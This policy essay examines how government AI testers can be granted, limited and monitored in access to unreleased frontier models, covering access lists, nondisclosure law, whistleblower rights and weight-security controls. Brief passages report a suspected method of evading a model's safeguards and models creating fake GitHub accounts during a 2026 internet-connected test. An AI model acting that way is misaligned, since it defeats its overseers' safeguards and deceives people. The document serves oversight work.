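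The EPA's system is the best template for AI testing because it protects companies' secrets without classifying them. It is also cheap to run. According to the filing, 288 contractor employees at 16 firms are cleared, an average of 18 per firm. The agency estimates that handling their access takes about 1,170 hours of staff time and costs $87,000 a year, or roughly $300 per person. A list of a few dozen model testers would cost very little compared with the test itself.

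Each contractor appoints a document control officer, who checks the list every month for names to add or delete and for people whose access should be broader or narrower. For example, a tester may need a model with reduced safeguards in June but only the scores in July. If the list recorded only "yes" or "no" for each person, she would still have access to the model in July.

The justification is the weakest part of the procedure. Applicants can choose one of four prepared statements or "Other". If an NSA employee ticked a box marked "testing", a reviewer six months later would have almost nothing to check. A one-sentence description of the employee's task would be more useful.

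Federal employees at the EPA need their immediate supervisor's signature for access to confidential material. According to an EPA training page, to renew their certification they must view the security briefing again and obtain a list of the confidential material officially in their possession. The list requirement is worth copying because it reminds people what they still have. According to EPA's *Privacy Act System of Records* (2009), the agency's records also cover everyone who has ever had authorisation. An investigator would need that history to see who had access on the day of a leak.

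Special access programmes are less suitable. Under Executive Order 13526, unless the president authorises someone else, only the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of Defense (now War), Energy, State and Homeland Security, and their principal deputies can create one. The Secretary of War could therefore set one up for NSA test results, but the Commerce Secretary couldn't do so for CAISI. The information must also be classified, which rules out most of what a company writes about its own training methods. But the agency head must reconsider each year whether a special access programme should exist, and every access list should have the same requirement, because a monthly review removes people who have finished their work but doesn't close a list that no longer has a purpose.

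The dissemination-list marking is the easiest to adopt, since any agency that designates a developer's document as CUI can use it now. The list replaces other limits on sharing, although it can't override a law, regulation or government-wide policy that provides for wider distribution. The marking is flawed because the list may name organisations as well as individuals, so an agency could comply by writing "NSA" on the attached sheet. A developer that asks for this marking should also ask that the list name individuals.

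### What auditors found

Agencies are worse at removing people from access lists than at adding them. In October 2023, the EPA's inspector general audited access to the agency's Integrated Risk Information System, a database on the health effects of chemicals. EPA OIG (2023) found that 64% of general user accounts on one of the system's applications had no legitimate business need for access, and that two users' accounts remained active for eight months after they left the agency.

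The EPA already had access rules for this database, but its staff didn't follow them. The confidential chemical-data list is separate and may be better maintained. People complain when adding a colleague takes too long, because it holds up work, but not when an old account stays open.

The simplest remedy is to end access unless someone renews it. Access under the EPA's list ends this way once a year, and a contractor employee whose clearance has lapsed must start again. A year is far too long for a 30-day test under the June order. An account for such a test could close automatically on the last day, and an official who needed more time would have to ask for it.

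An accurate access list also does not show what readers did. AgencyIQ's *EPA OIG chides EPA for consistency and transparency in decisions*, a trade report on another inspector general's audit, reports that some of the EPA's systems for confidential chemical data could not properly track edits before September 2021, so the agency might have known who could open a record but not who had changed it.

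Special access rosters are difficult for outsiders to assess. An agency head can restrict inspection of a programme to the director of the Information Security Oversight Office and one other employee, or to the director alone if the programme is extraordinarily sensitive. This protects the secret, but a developer would have to trust that the roster is accurate.

### How many readers are too many

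A simple calculation shows why surplus names matter. Suppose each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, and that one reader's behaviour has no effect on another's. The 0.1% is an illustrative figure, since nobody has measured the real rate for people who handle model information. The chance that nobody leaks is 0.999 multiplied by itself once for each reader, so for *n* readers:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

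| Readers | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 2% |
| 200 | about 18% |
| 2,000 | about 86% |

If 64% of the people on a 200-person access list did not need access, the same share as for the accounts at the EPA, removing them would leave 72 people and lower the chance of a leak from about 18% to about 7%.

The assumption of independence leaves out shared systems and the influence readers have on each other. If all 200 readers use the same server, one break-in can expose everything, and removing 100 of them may barely reduce that risk. An official who sees colleagues discussing test results over lunch may become careless too, and a person on a long list may think that nobody could trace a leak to her. The formula also treats every reader and every leak alike, although an administrator who can copy the weights could do far more damage than an analyst who has read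 one score.

A short list may leave out the person who would have understood the results. For example, a model might pass every hacking test but give strangely good answers about the controls of a water plant. Twenty software specialists might see nothing worrying in those answers, while an engineer who had worked in such a plant would be alarmed.

The same arithmetic can help officials decide whether to add her. As the twenty-first reader, she raises the chance of a leak by about 0.1 percentage points. If she has a 1% chance of spotting a serious danger that everyone else would miss, adding her is worthwhile unless a leak would be more than about ten times as harmful as missing the danger. These numbers are also invented, but the comparison suggests that officials should add someone with rare knowledge more readily than a fifth person who knows what the other four know.

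Sometimes there is no time for the full procedure. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head disclose classified information to people who are not otherwise eligible if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must share as little information as possible with as few people as possible, and promptly tell whoever originated it. An agreement with a developer could include a similar exception. If testers discovered that a model could shut down hospital computers, they could call an outside expert that night and inform the company the next morning.

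### People who don't fit neatly

Supervisors should see only what their own duties require, though they often assume they can see whatever their staff can. A supervisor managing a tester usually needs to know whether the work is on schedule, which she can learn from a summary. If she has to decide whether to warn power companies, she needs the results themselves and should be listed separately, with that reason recorded beside her name.

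System administrators can often open every file but have no reason to read any of them. Leaving them off the access list understates how many people can see the information. They should be listed under a separate heading and complete the same briefing and signature as everyone else. Where possible, the agency should encrypt the files so that administrators can maintain the system without being able to read them.

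**Lawyers** tend to need one part of the material for a short time. A lawyer deciding whether a test is legal must know what the testers plan to do, but seldom needs to see the model's answers. The sponsor can add her to the access list for that question, with an end date. If a dispute is about the answers, she will need to see those too.

**Contractors** bring skills that agencies lack, but they may work for another AI developer now or next year. CUI markings let an agency share a document with contractors, exclude them, or restrict it to federal employees. These markings are based on a person's employer, so they can't distinguish a contractor with no other clients from one who also advises a rival lab. The sponsor has to ask about other clients before the official decides.

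**Staff on loan from another agency** have managers at both agencies. A CISA engineer lent to CAISI for three months needs the information for CAISI's test, but her managers at CISA do not gain a need to know just because she works for them. Her entry on the access list should name the office whose task she is doing and expire when the loan ends.

Classified results can also move between agencies without anyone being on loan. One agency may pass another's classified information to a third without asking if the recipients meet the three conditions, unless the originating agency has marked it as requiring permission. Under the Information Security Oversight Office's text, the whole Department of Defense is a single agency for this purpose, with an exception for intelligence sources, methods and activities. A developer dealing with the NSA, which is part of that department, may therefore be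 dealing with an organisation that, under this rule, includes the Army, Navy and Air Force.

**Political appointees** are not exempt from the three conditions. But a career official will find it hard to tell a cabinet secretary's deputy that he doesn't need a document. Refusing is easier if the list separates conclusions from evidence, because an appointee deciding on policy usually needs to know that a model is dangerous rather than how to make it so.

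The order is more lenient with appointees who have left office. An agency may waive need-to-know for people who held senior policy-making posts by presidential appointment, if it decides in writing that giving them access is consistent with national security. They can see only items that they originated, reviewed, signed or received in office. This is reasonable for a former official writing a memoir, but it would worry a developer whose rival had just hired that official. An agreement on model information should therefore require the agency to tell the developer before granting a waiver.

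### Foreign nationals and the June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's models restricted access by nationality. The directive of 12 June 2026 required the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees, and the company had to disable both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

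Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a method of getting around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, which supports the administration's action, reports that officials also feared use by military intelligence in China or Russia. On 26 June, Commerce allowed specific trusted partners, including their foreign employees, to have access. It lifted the controls on Fable four days later.

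The directive restricted a company's users rather than government readers, but an agency could also struggle to apply a nationality rule quickly if nobody had recorded people's nationalities. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for this. If a government list included citizenship, an agency that received a similar order could suspend three testers and let the other seventeen continue.

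Nationality may not be a good test of risk. The America First Policy Institute states that over half the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and regards unvetted Chinese staff as a substantial insider threat. The concern is legitimate, because foreign governments can pressure their citizens, especially those with family at home. But if the estimate is right, excluding every foreign national would also remove about half of the people best able to repair a dangerous model. The institute also notes that the directive, as reported, covered only the two named models, so foreign staff could still have used a more capable successor.

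Agencies can already mark CUI "NOFORN", which bars foreign nationals from seeing it. Using this marking on a test result could prevent the government from warning the right person. Suppose CAISI finds a way around a model's safeguards and marks the report NOFORN, and the engineer who built those safeguards is Canadian. Her American colleagues could read the report but couldn't show it to her.

More precise markings let an agency release a document to named countries, or allow foreign recipients to look at it without keeping a copy. Either marking could let a British tester help with a particular problem, provided the developer had agreed to it. For an engineer at the developer, it would be better to vet her individually and put her on a named list.

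### Who decides

A developer has no formal say in who can see classified information, because need-to-know is by definition decided within the executive branch. It has little more say over CUI. Only the agency that designated the information can attach a dissemination list, although it may approve an authorised holder's request for one. The developer has the most influence earlier, when it decides what to hand over and who gets an account.

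There is a good case for giving developers a say in who goes on an access list, because they bear most of the loss if a training method leaks and may know, for example, that a proposed tester recently interviewed with a competitor. An agency that decides alone can also withhold its reasons. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted frontier models by August 2026, with no published criteria for choosing them. These are organisations rather than individual officials, but a company that knows so little about how the government chooses its trusted partners has little reason to trust it to choose who sees the company's information.

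A full veto would go too far, however. A developer could use it to exclude the most skilled tester, or the one who had criticised its previous model. The developer could also stall, since a ten-day argument uses up a third of a 30-day review.

The best arrangement is probably a joint one, with different rules for different information. Both sides should approve each person who gets an account on the developer's servers or sees information about training methods. The developer would have perhaps two working days to object, and could do so only on agreed grounds, such as a conflict of interest or a task that doesn't require the information. A senior official outside the test team would answer objections in writing. De Mooy proposes written reasons and an appeal for developers that dispute the result of a review, and the same approach would work here. If the two sides still disagreed, the developer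 could withhold that item, since the scheme is voluntary.

The agency alone should decide which offices receive test results, because a company that shared the decision could stop officials from warning each other about its own product. The agency should tell the developer which offices have received the results.

The NSA may be unable to give a developer the names of some NSA staff. Executive Order 13526 lets officials who classify documents identify themselves by a personal identifier instead of a name. The developer's copy of the access list could likewise show "Tester 14", with her task and dates of access, while the agency kept the record of who she was. The developer couldn't check her for conflicts of interest, so the agency would have to do so and confirm the result in writing.

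## What officials must sign and which laws bind them

Suppose a CAISI engineer on an access list is about to test an unreleased model. Her agency may have an agreement with the developer, and she may have signed her own undertaking. Federal law makes it a crime for her to disclose a company's trade secrets even if she has signed nothing.

Agreements, personal undertakings and statutes each leave a gap. Under an agreement, the developer can complain to the agency, but an engineer handling the information may never have read it. A personal undertaking sets out her duties, but she may owe them to her employer rather than to the developer. Statutes apply even if nobody signed anything, but they mostly concern disclosure and contain little about storage or use.

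### The agreement between agency and developer

NIST hasn't published CAISI's agreements with AI developers, but it has published templates for other companies. Its *Non-Disclosure Agreement for Receipt of Proprietary Information* (2016) is a two-page form for receiving a company's secrets. Its *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) is a longer contract for joint research with a company. Both predate today's frontier models, and companies can negotiate changes, so CAISI's actual terms may be much better.

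| Clause | Nondisclosure template | Cooperative research template |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the information | Written information marked "confidential"; for spoken information, a written summary within 30 days | Confidential information developed entirely at private expense; the company must put a notice on it |
| Permitted use | Internal experiments or evaluation | Purposes in the attached research plan |
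| Named recipients | NIST employees, by name | NIST's project team, which only NIST employees may join |
| Onward sharing | Only to NIST employees who need to review it | Only with the company's written consent, unless the law requires release |
| Security conditions | The care NIST takes with similar information of its own, and at least reasonable care | "Best efforts" |
| Notice of a breach | None | None, though NIST must report requests for the information |
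| Return or destruction | None | Return or destroy material at the end |
| Duration | Covers one year of disclosures; duty of care ends three years after receipt | Secrecy duties outlast the agreement |
| Remedies | None | Signatories try to agree; if they can't, either side may end the agreement |

The definition of protected information needs the most rewriting for AI. If a developer explains a training method on a call, the nondisclosure form requires NIST to protect what it heard only if the developer sends a written summary within 30 days. That summary is another copy of the secret. LBNL (2018), a template agreement from an Energy Department laboratory, also protects only marked information, but a model's answers appear on a tester's screen unmarked. An agreement for model testing should therefore cover everything a tester sees through her account or hears from the developer's staff.

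Test results need their own line in the definition. The cooperative research template treats data first produced during the project separately from the company's secrets and lets both sides use that data for their own purposes. Each side gets 30 days to check anything the other wants to publish. But if a score showing that a model can break into bank systems is never published, NIST could still describe it in a briefing without that review.

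Both templates name the recipients, which suggests that an access list would be familiar to NIST's lawyers. The cooperative template allows only NIST employees as recipients, which would be a problem for CAISI because evaluators from across government may take part in its tests. The agreement needs to cover those evaluators explicitly. The *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* template from NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, provides for an updated list of contractor staff that companies in the project can see on request. It also disclaims responsibility for the contractors' conduct, so a developer should ask each contractor to sign a direct agreement with the developer.

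The ban on onward sharing should state that other federal agencies count as outsiders. The cooperative template bars disclosure to any other "person, firm, corporation, partnership, association or other entity". A developer would argue that "other entity" includes the NSA, but explicit wording would make that argument unnecessary.

The security clauses are too vague to guide a tester. They require "best efforts," which leaves unclear whether she may open the model on a laptop at home. An attached list of required controls would make this clear.

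Neither template requires NIST to tell the developer about a leak. A developer that hears quickly can close an account or change a password, so the agreement should set a deadline for notice, perhaps 24 hours. That period should start when someone suspects a breach, because proving one could take weeks.

How long a confidentiality duty should last depends on the information. A release date stops being secret on launch day, while a training method could still be valuable ten years later. The nondisclosure template's three-year limit is also oddly drafted, because it ends the duty of care without mentioning the paragraph that promises secrecy and limits use. Lawyers could argue about whether that paragraph still applies after three years.

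### The official's own signature

Each recipient signs and dates NIST's nondisclosure template under the words "Read and Acknowledged". The signature shows that they have seen the agreement, but they don't promise the developer anything. A better undertaking would be a one-page promise to use the model only for a named test, discuss it only with people on the access list, report mistakes immediately, and keep the information secret after changing jobs.

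The Office of Personnel Management has also produced a general nondisclosure form for federal employees. Its May draft, *Confidential Government Information Nondisclosure Agreement* (2026), covered "non-public, confidential, or proprietary information" that employees create or obtain at work. In November, two House Democrats introduced a bill to block funding for the form (Wagner, 2026, *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*). The final version, released in December, is a certification rather than a contract, but attorneys still expect it to discourage whistleblowers (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes NDA, albeit with concessions*). Each agency decides whether its staff must sign (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump admin signs off on NDA for federal employees*).

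A general form is a poor substitute for an agreement about a particular model. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Takes Aim at Press Leaks With NDAs for Federal Workers* reports that the draft definition included information on internal agency operations, personnel matters and procurement. An engineer who has promised to keep nearly everything in her office confidential may not realise that one training method is far more sensitive than the rest. But a signed general form can still help prosecutors, because it is evidence that she knew about her duty.

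### The Trade Secrets Act and related laws

The main statute is the *Trade Secrets Act* (18 U.S.C. § 1905). It forbids federal officers and employees from disclosing, without legal authority, what they learn through their work about a company's trade secrets, processes or operations. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be dismissed.

To convict a federal employee, prosecutors must prove that the employee disclosed confidential information and knew that a law, regulation or official agency policy forbade it, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived page of its manual for prosecutors. A signed undertaking makes that knowledge much easier to prove. An official who accidentally leaves her notes on a train has probably not committed this crime.

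The Act also misses some people. It covers certain private-sector employees on assignment to an agency, but doesn't mention ordinary contractors. It applies to someone "being an officer or employee", so an official who discloses information after resigning may fall outside it.

Prosecutors rarely use the Trade Secrets Act. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page of federal court statistics, counts two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026. Nextgov's *What is the Trade Secrets Act?* (1996) also described prosecutions as rare. Leaks may be more common than prosecutions under the Act, since investigators may fail to find the source, an agency may dismiss someone without a trial, and prosecutors may choose a different law.

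Prosecutors can choose from several laws. No single statute makes every unauthorised disclosure of protected government information a crime, and prosecutors frequently rely on the Espionage Act (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023). That law covers national defence information, so it suits a leak of a model's classified score on a hacking test better than a leak of a customer list. The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal trade secrets (Congressional Research Service, 2024). An official who sold a training method to a rival could be charged under it, but one who boasted about the method at a party probably couldn't, because the law requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner.

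Section 3710a of title 15, which authorises cooperative research agreements, adds protection for information covered by them. The agency may not disclose trade secrets obtained from its partner. For up to five years, it may also protect results of the joint work that would count as trade secrets if the partner had supplied them. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009), a public summary, applies the five-year limit to both kinds of information, but the statute applies it only to the results. A developer should have the longer protection for its own information written into the agreement, along with a promise to protect the results, since the statute permits the agency to protect them but does not require it.

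### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

The Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is the leading decision on whether the government must pay when it decides to use or publish a company's secret.

Monsanto, a pesticide maker, spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave the EPA to register its products. Under a 1978 law, the EPA could consider this data when a competitor applied to register a product, and could publish some of it. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment.

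The Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. Whether the government had taken them depended on what it had promised when Monsanto handed over each set of data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could EPA use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing on the EPA's use or disclosure of this data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for data the company designated as trade secrets | Yes, if the EPA broke the promise and Monsanto didn't receive fair compensation |
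| After 30 September 1978 | Only the limited protection in the new law | No, if the EPA kept within that law |

Monsanto couldn't rely on the Trade Secrets Act for the earliest period. The Court held that the Act only punishes unauthorised disclosure and does not guarantee secrecy to companies that submit data. It gives even less assurance about how an agency uses the data internally.

A developer that shows officials a training method without an explicit promise of confidentiality is in much the same position as Monsanto before 1972. The unpublished August 2026 framework may contain such a promise, but companies have no copy to cite, so a developer should get the promise in a separate signed document.

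The ruling would help a developer only after the damage was done. The Court held that Monsanto's remedy was to seek compensation under the Tucker Act, which allows certain claims against the United States, and that the lower court was wrong to order the EPA to stop. A developer would have to prove how much value its method had lost. A takings claim also suits an agency's official decision much better than a leak by an employee who disobeyed orders.

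### Enforcing a promise

Executive Order 14409 creates no enforceable rights, but the Tucker Act allows claims against the United States for broken contracts, so a developer with a signed agreement can try to sue.

NIST's cooperative template would make that difficult. It is hard to prove that someone broke a promise of "best efforts", and the template excludes liability for damage to the company's property. If the signatories disagree, the dispute clause offers termination as the only way out. During the dispute, both sides must continue their work as NIST's unit director instructs, so a developer that discovered a leak could end up leaving the tester's account open.

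The most useful remedy is a right to suspend access immediately. The agreement could also require the agency to remove a suspected person from the access list, preserve evidence and answer a complaint within a week. Agencies will usually refuse to promise unlimited compensation, because federal law restricts them from committing money that Congress hasn't appropriated.

Under the cooperative template, no contract exists until the company, NIST's chief counsel and two NIST directors have signed. A tester's spoken promise of confidentiality to a developer probably binds no one except perhaps the tester.

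Suing an individual official is even harder. The contract in NIST's nondisclosure template is between NIST and the company, so a tester who only acknowledged it would have a good defence if sued for breach. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, although they can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information.

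Other laws let the owner of a trade secret sue someone who steals it and seek double damages, a court order and legal fees. But when an official causes harm while doing her job, federal law generally makes the United States the defendant in her place. Even if she had to pay personally, she could never cover the value of a frontier training method.

### What no signature can forbid

No agreement can take away a federal employee's right to report wrongdoing lawfully. For example, if a tester finds that a model gives dangerous help with weapons and her manager tells her to leave the finding out of the report, she can take it to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, even if she has promised the developer total secrecy.

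Section 2302(b)(13) of title 5 bars agencies from imposing a nondisclosure agreement unless its text tells employees that their right to blow the whistle overrides it, as *OSC Strongly Enforces the Prohibition Against Employee Gag Orders That Chill Whistleblowing* (2024) explains. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC), which published the document, investigates retaliation against federal whistleblowers.

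The required statement preserves employees' rights and duties concerning classified information, communications to Congress and other whistleblower protections. It also preserves their right to report violations of law, mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. In its guidance, the firearms agency ATF tells staff to add the statement to any form, policy, agreement or email that contains a nondisclosure provision. In ATF's version, employees may report to an inspector general "or the Office of Special Counsel". NIST's two templates omit the Office of Special Counsel, so an agency that reuses them should update the wording.

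An agreement without the statement can still be valid. *Prohibited Personnel Practice 13*, from the MSPB, the board that hears federal employees' appeals, says an agency may enforce one if it gives the affected employees actual notice of their rights. For former employees, a notice on the agency's website is enough. The Export-Import Bank treats the missing words as if they were there, according to its *Whistleblower Protection and Non-Disclosure Policies, Forms or Agreements*. These exceptions are useful for old agreements, but a developer asking for a new undertaking has no reason to rely on them.

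ATF advises that employees may make protected disclosures to anyone, including people outside their agency. But the law generally doesn't protect public disclosure of information that a statute specifically prohibits releasing or that an executive order requires to be kept secret. A tester worried about a classified score or a trade secret is therefore much safer going to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel than to a reporter. The developer also benefits when testers use these offices, so its undertaking should include contact details for both.

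The breach-notice clause needs an exception for these reports. If an agency had to tell the developer about every disclosure outside the access list, the developer could learn that a tester had complained about it. For the same reason, a developer cannot ask officials to consult it before speaking to Congress.

### Using a test model for other work

A rule against disclosure wouldn't prevent the NSA from using a test model to break into a foreign network, because the agency could keep every detail secret. *Monsanto* shows that the Trade Secrets Act doesn't protect against internal use either. The law firm Morgan Lewis' analysis, *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), treats limits on use as a separate term for developers to secure, alongside confidentiality and nondisclosure.

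Using the model for **intelligence** work would breach NIST's nondisclosure template as ordinarily read, because the template permits only internal experiments and evaluation. Under the cooperative template, whether such work is allowed depends on the research plan. According to NIST, the CAISI agreements are also meant to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". An intelligence analyst comparing American and Chinese models could plausibly use test scores for that purpose, but running the model against a foreign target is a different kind of use. The agreement should permit agencies to use the model only for the test, and list separately who may use the results and for what.

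Whether to use test results in **procurement** is harder to settle. An agency would be foolish to buy software without considering a serious weakness it had found in testing. But if only one bidder had volunteered for testing, the agency would know only that company's faults, and other developers would learn not to volunteer. A fair compromise would let purchasing officials see results only when every bidder has taken the same test, with an exception for urgent security flaws.

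**Enforcement** is a more immediate worry for developers because CAISI's parent department imposed the June export controls on Anthropic's models. A developer could reasonably fear that the department would use a candid answer to a tester to justify the next restriction.

The agreement could keep enforcement staff off the access list but let a senior official send them specific evidence of serious wrongdoing or danger. The official would record the reasons, and would tell the developer unless that would damage an investigation. A complete ban on using test information for enforcement would be too strict, because testers could find evidence of a crime or an immediate danger. The agency also couldn't lawfully forbid testers to report such evidence to an inspector general.

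### Investments and later jobs

A tester who owns shares in a developer has a reason to soften a bad result, or to leak it if the shares are in a rival. Section 208 of title 18 makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take part personally and substantially in a matter that affects their financial interests or those of a spouse, a minor child, or a company with which they are negotiating a job. Exemptions cover some small shareholdings and diversified funds. An agreement could set a stricter rule for the few dozen people on a test's access list, such as no direct shareholdings in any frontier developer.

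Federal ethics rules also prohibit employees from using non-public information for private gain, which would cover a bet on a model's release date. Crop reports have much stronger protection under section 1902 of title 18. An official who trades on an unpublished crop report, or wilfully leaks one, can go to prison for up to ten years, compared with a maximum of one year under the Trade Secrets Act. No equivalent offence specifically covers AI release dates, although they can also move share prices.

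The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE, carry out independent assessments. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. This would reduce the centres' conflicts of interest, but their employees could still own shares in an AI company or leave to work for one.

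The law mostly allows officials to leave for jobs at AI developers. Section 207 of title 18 permanently bars former officials from contacting the government on a new employer's behalf about a specific matter in which they took part personally and substantially. It doesn't stop a tester from joining a rival of the company whose model she tested, or from advising her new colleagues internally. Her undertaking and ordinary trade secret law would still forbid her to reveal what she had learned, but the first developer would struggle to prove that an idea had come from her.

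A waiting period before such a move would help, but a two-year ban would drive away good candidates, because many people who can test frontier models come from AI companies and expect to return. A shorter period, perhaps six months, is reasonable for the few officials who learn training methods. For others, the agency could close their accounts and hold an exit interview to remind them of their duties.

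## Access controls and logs set by the developer

Technical controls prevent some of the mistakes an engineer can still make after signing an agreement, such as lending a colleague her password or leaving a test account open. They also make theft slower and easier to trace. How well they work depends largely on where the model runs, because whoever runs the computers decides who can log in and what the logs record.

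### Three places to run the model

A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let officials query it. It can install a copy in an isolated government facility, a guarded room whose computers have no internet connection. Or it can give the agency the weights to run on its own systems. The table shows who would normally be responsible for what under each arrangement, though an agreement could change most of these responsibilities.

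| | Developer's servers | Isolated government facility | Government receives the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates accounts | Developer, from the agency's access list | Agency, ideally with the developer's approval | Agency |
| Who holds the encryption keys | Developer | Developer and agency can hold one share each | Agency |
| Who sees the logs | Developer | Agency; the developer sees what the agreement allows | Agency |
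| What one insider could take | A tester: answers and a password | A tester: answers. An administrator: possibly the weights | An administrator: the weights and everything needed to run them |
| Who could stop it | Developer, within minutes | Agency at once; developer when the keys next need renewing | Agency only |

The weights are safest on the developer's servers, because keeping them there creates no new copy. RUSI considers querying a model one of the two least risky kinds of access overall, but still rates the risk of theft as medium because someone can collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends that companies limit queries per login, starting at the third of its five security levels.

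Testers can also learn more than the model's answers without receiving the weights file. On the developer's machines, they could see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, or retrain a copy on their own data. RUSI calls this grey-box access. It thinks full access to the weights and training data probably gives the most accurate risk assessments, so an agency may have good reason to ask for more than a login. But the developer could keep the weights on its own servers and give testers tools to inspect them there.

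The main weakness of this arrangement is that officials must trust the developer to show them the right model. A developer could secretly give the test accounts a safer version than the one it plans to sell. Developers could reduce suspicion of such a swap by giving the agency a digital fingerprint of the weights file, which an inspector could compare with the released model.

An isolated facility gives the agency more privacy. The developer delivers encrypted weights, and each side holds one share of the key, so neither can unlock the file alone. If the computers require both shares every morning, the developer can end the test by withholding its share. While the weights are unlocked, an administrator who controls the machine could read them from its memory.

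Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area, and proves to the key holders which software it is running before they release the key. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step for protecting weights. They considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for production in mid-2024, so a developer should check its current readiness.

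Isolation also protects outsiders from the model. The models that British testers connected to the internet in July 2026 created fake GitHub accounts, which they could not have done from a sealed room. But to test such behaviour there, the agency would have to build a realistic imitation of the internet, and it would need enough specialised chips to run the model. Preparing the room could easily use up the 30 days that the June order allows, so agencies should build it before any developer submits a model.

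Handing over the weights gives officials the most freedom, and Senator Warner's bill S.5061 would require it. The NSA could alter the model, run millions of tests and keep its methods secret from the company. The NSA may also guard some things better than the company does. RAND's fifth security level, which it considered impossible to reach in 2024, includes protection equivalent to the rules for the most tightly held classified information, which the NSA already works under.

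A second copy still adds risk, however well the NSA guards it. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 5% chance of stealing the weights from the developer in a given year and, independently, a 1% chance of stealing them from the NSA. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.99), or about 6%.

The developer's servers are therefore the best choice for most unclassified tests, and an isolated facility is best for classified tests. An agency should receive the weights outright only if it has to change or inspect the model in ways that neither option permits.

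### Five controls

RUSI makes developers responsible for the technical controls against every risk it lists, from theft to forgotten accounts, and makes most procedures and contract terms a joint responsibility. Its framework covers independent evaluators rather than governments, and an intelligence agency will accept fewer conditions than a small testing company would. Google, itself a developer, supported the work. But the split makes sense for a model on the developer's own servers, since only the developer can configure those servers.

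Agencies already have a vocabulary for such conditions in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal systems, sorted into 20 families with two-letter codes. A developer that asks for "AC-6" will get a quicker answer from an agency's security office than one that asks for "strict access". RAND's levels are instead used to estimate what kind of attacker a set of controls could stop: amateurs at level 1, professional hackers making a moderate effort at level 2, criminal syndicates and insiders at level 3, most operations by leading intelligence agencies at level 4, and those agencies' top-priority operations at level 5.

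| Control | Meaning in a model test | Closest NIST families | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each account can do only what its user's task requires | Access Control (AC) | 1 |
| Two-person approval | Two people must agree before a sensitive action goes ahead | Access Control (AC) | 3 |
| Managed devices | Testers use only computers whose software and settings a security team controls | Configuration Management (CM); Identification and Authentication (IA) | 1 for assigned devices; 4 for heavily restricted ones |
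| Export limits | The system blocks or slows the removal of data | System and Communications Protection (SC); Media Protection (MP) | 3 for interfaces that resist copying; 4 for speed limits built into hardware |
| Tamper-evident logs | Nobody can change an entry without leaving a trace | Audit and Accountability (AU) | 2 for logs that users can add to but not edit; 4 for protection in hardware |

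RAND's security level 2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Every official with a login is an insider, so a government test should start at level 3.

**Least privilege** should apply to administrators as well as testers. A tester needs to send queries but doesn't need to create accounts or turn off the model's safeguards. The administrator who creates her account doesn't need to query the model. Someone who can do both could open an account under a false name, query the model and then delete the account.

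**Two-person approval** suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as copying weights, raising a speed limit or switching off a log. If one administrator in 1,000 would steal the weights, and each person's honesty were independent of the other's, both would be dishonest in only one pair in a million. Two friends on the same team are much less independent, so the agreement should require one approval from the developer and one from the agency. Requiring two people for every query would be a mistake, because they would soon approve everything without reading it.

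**Managed devices** are a source of dispute because a developer will want to monitor any machine that reaches its model, while the NSA can't let a private company install monitoring software on a government network. The developer could instead lend each tester a locked-down laptop that connects only to the test service. RAND recommends something similar at its fourth level and compares the restricted interface to a Chromebook's.

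**Export limits** have to cover ways of taking out small amounts of information as well as large ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a third level of protection for training methods that bans removable storage and controls the clipboard and screen capture. A tester could still photograph the screen with a phone, so RAND's fourth security level for model weights also keeps personal devices away from the equipment.

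The CIA lacked these controls when an employee stole a large collection of its hacking tools in the spring of 2016. WikiLeaks began publishing the tools in March 2017. The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force reviewed the theft that October, and Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version of its report in 2020. The task force found that staff had shared administrator passwords, most of the sensitive tools were not separated from one another, removable media had no effective controls, and users could reach old data indefinitely.

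The logging was just as bad. The stolen data was on a system that did not monitor users' activity and lacked robust server auditing, so the CIA discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The task force estimated that the employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, an almost 190-fold range that shows how little the agency could reconstruct. The task force added that if a foreign state had taken the data and not published it, the CIA might still not have known.

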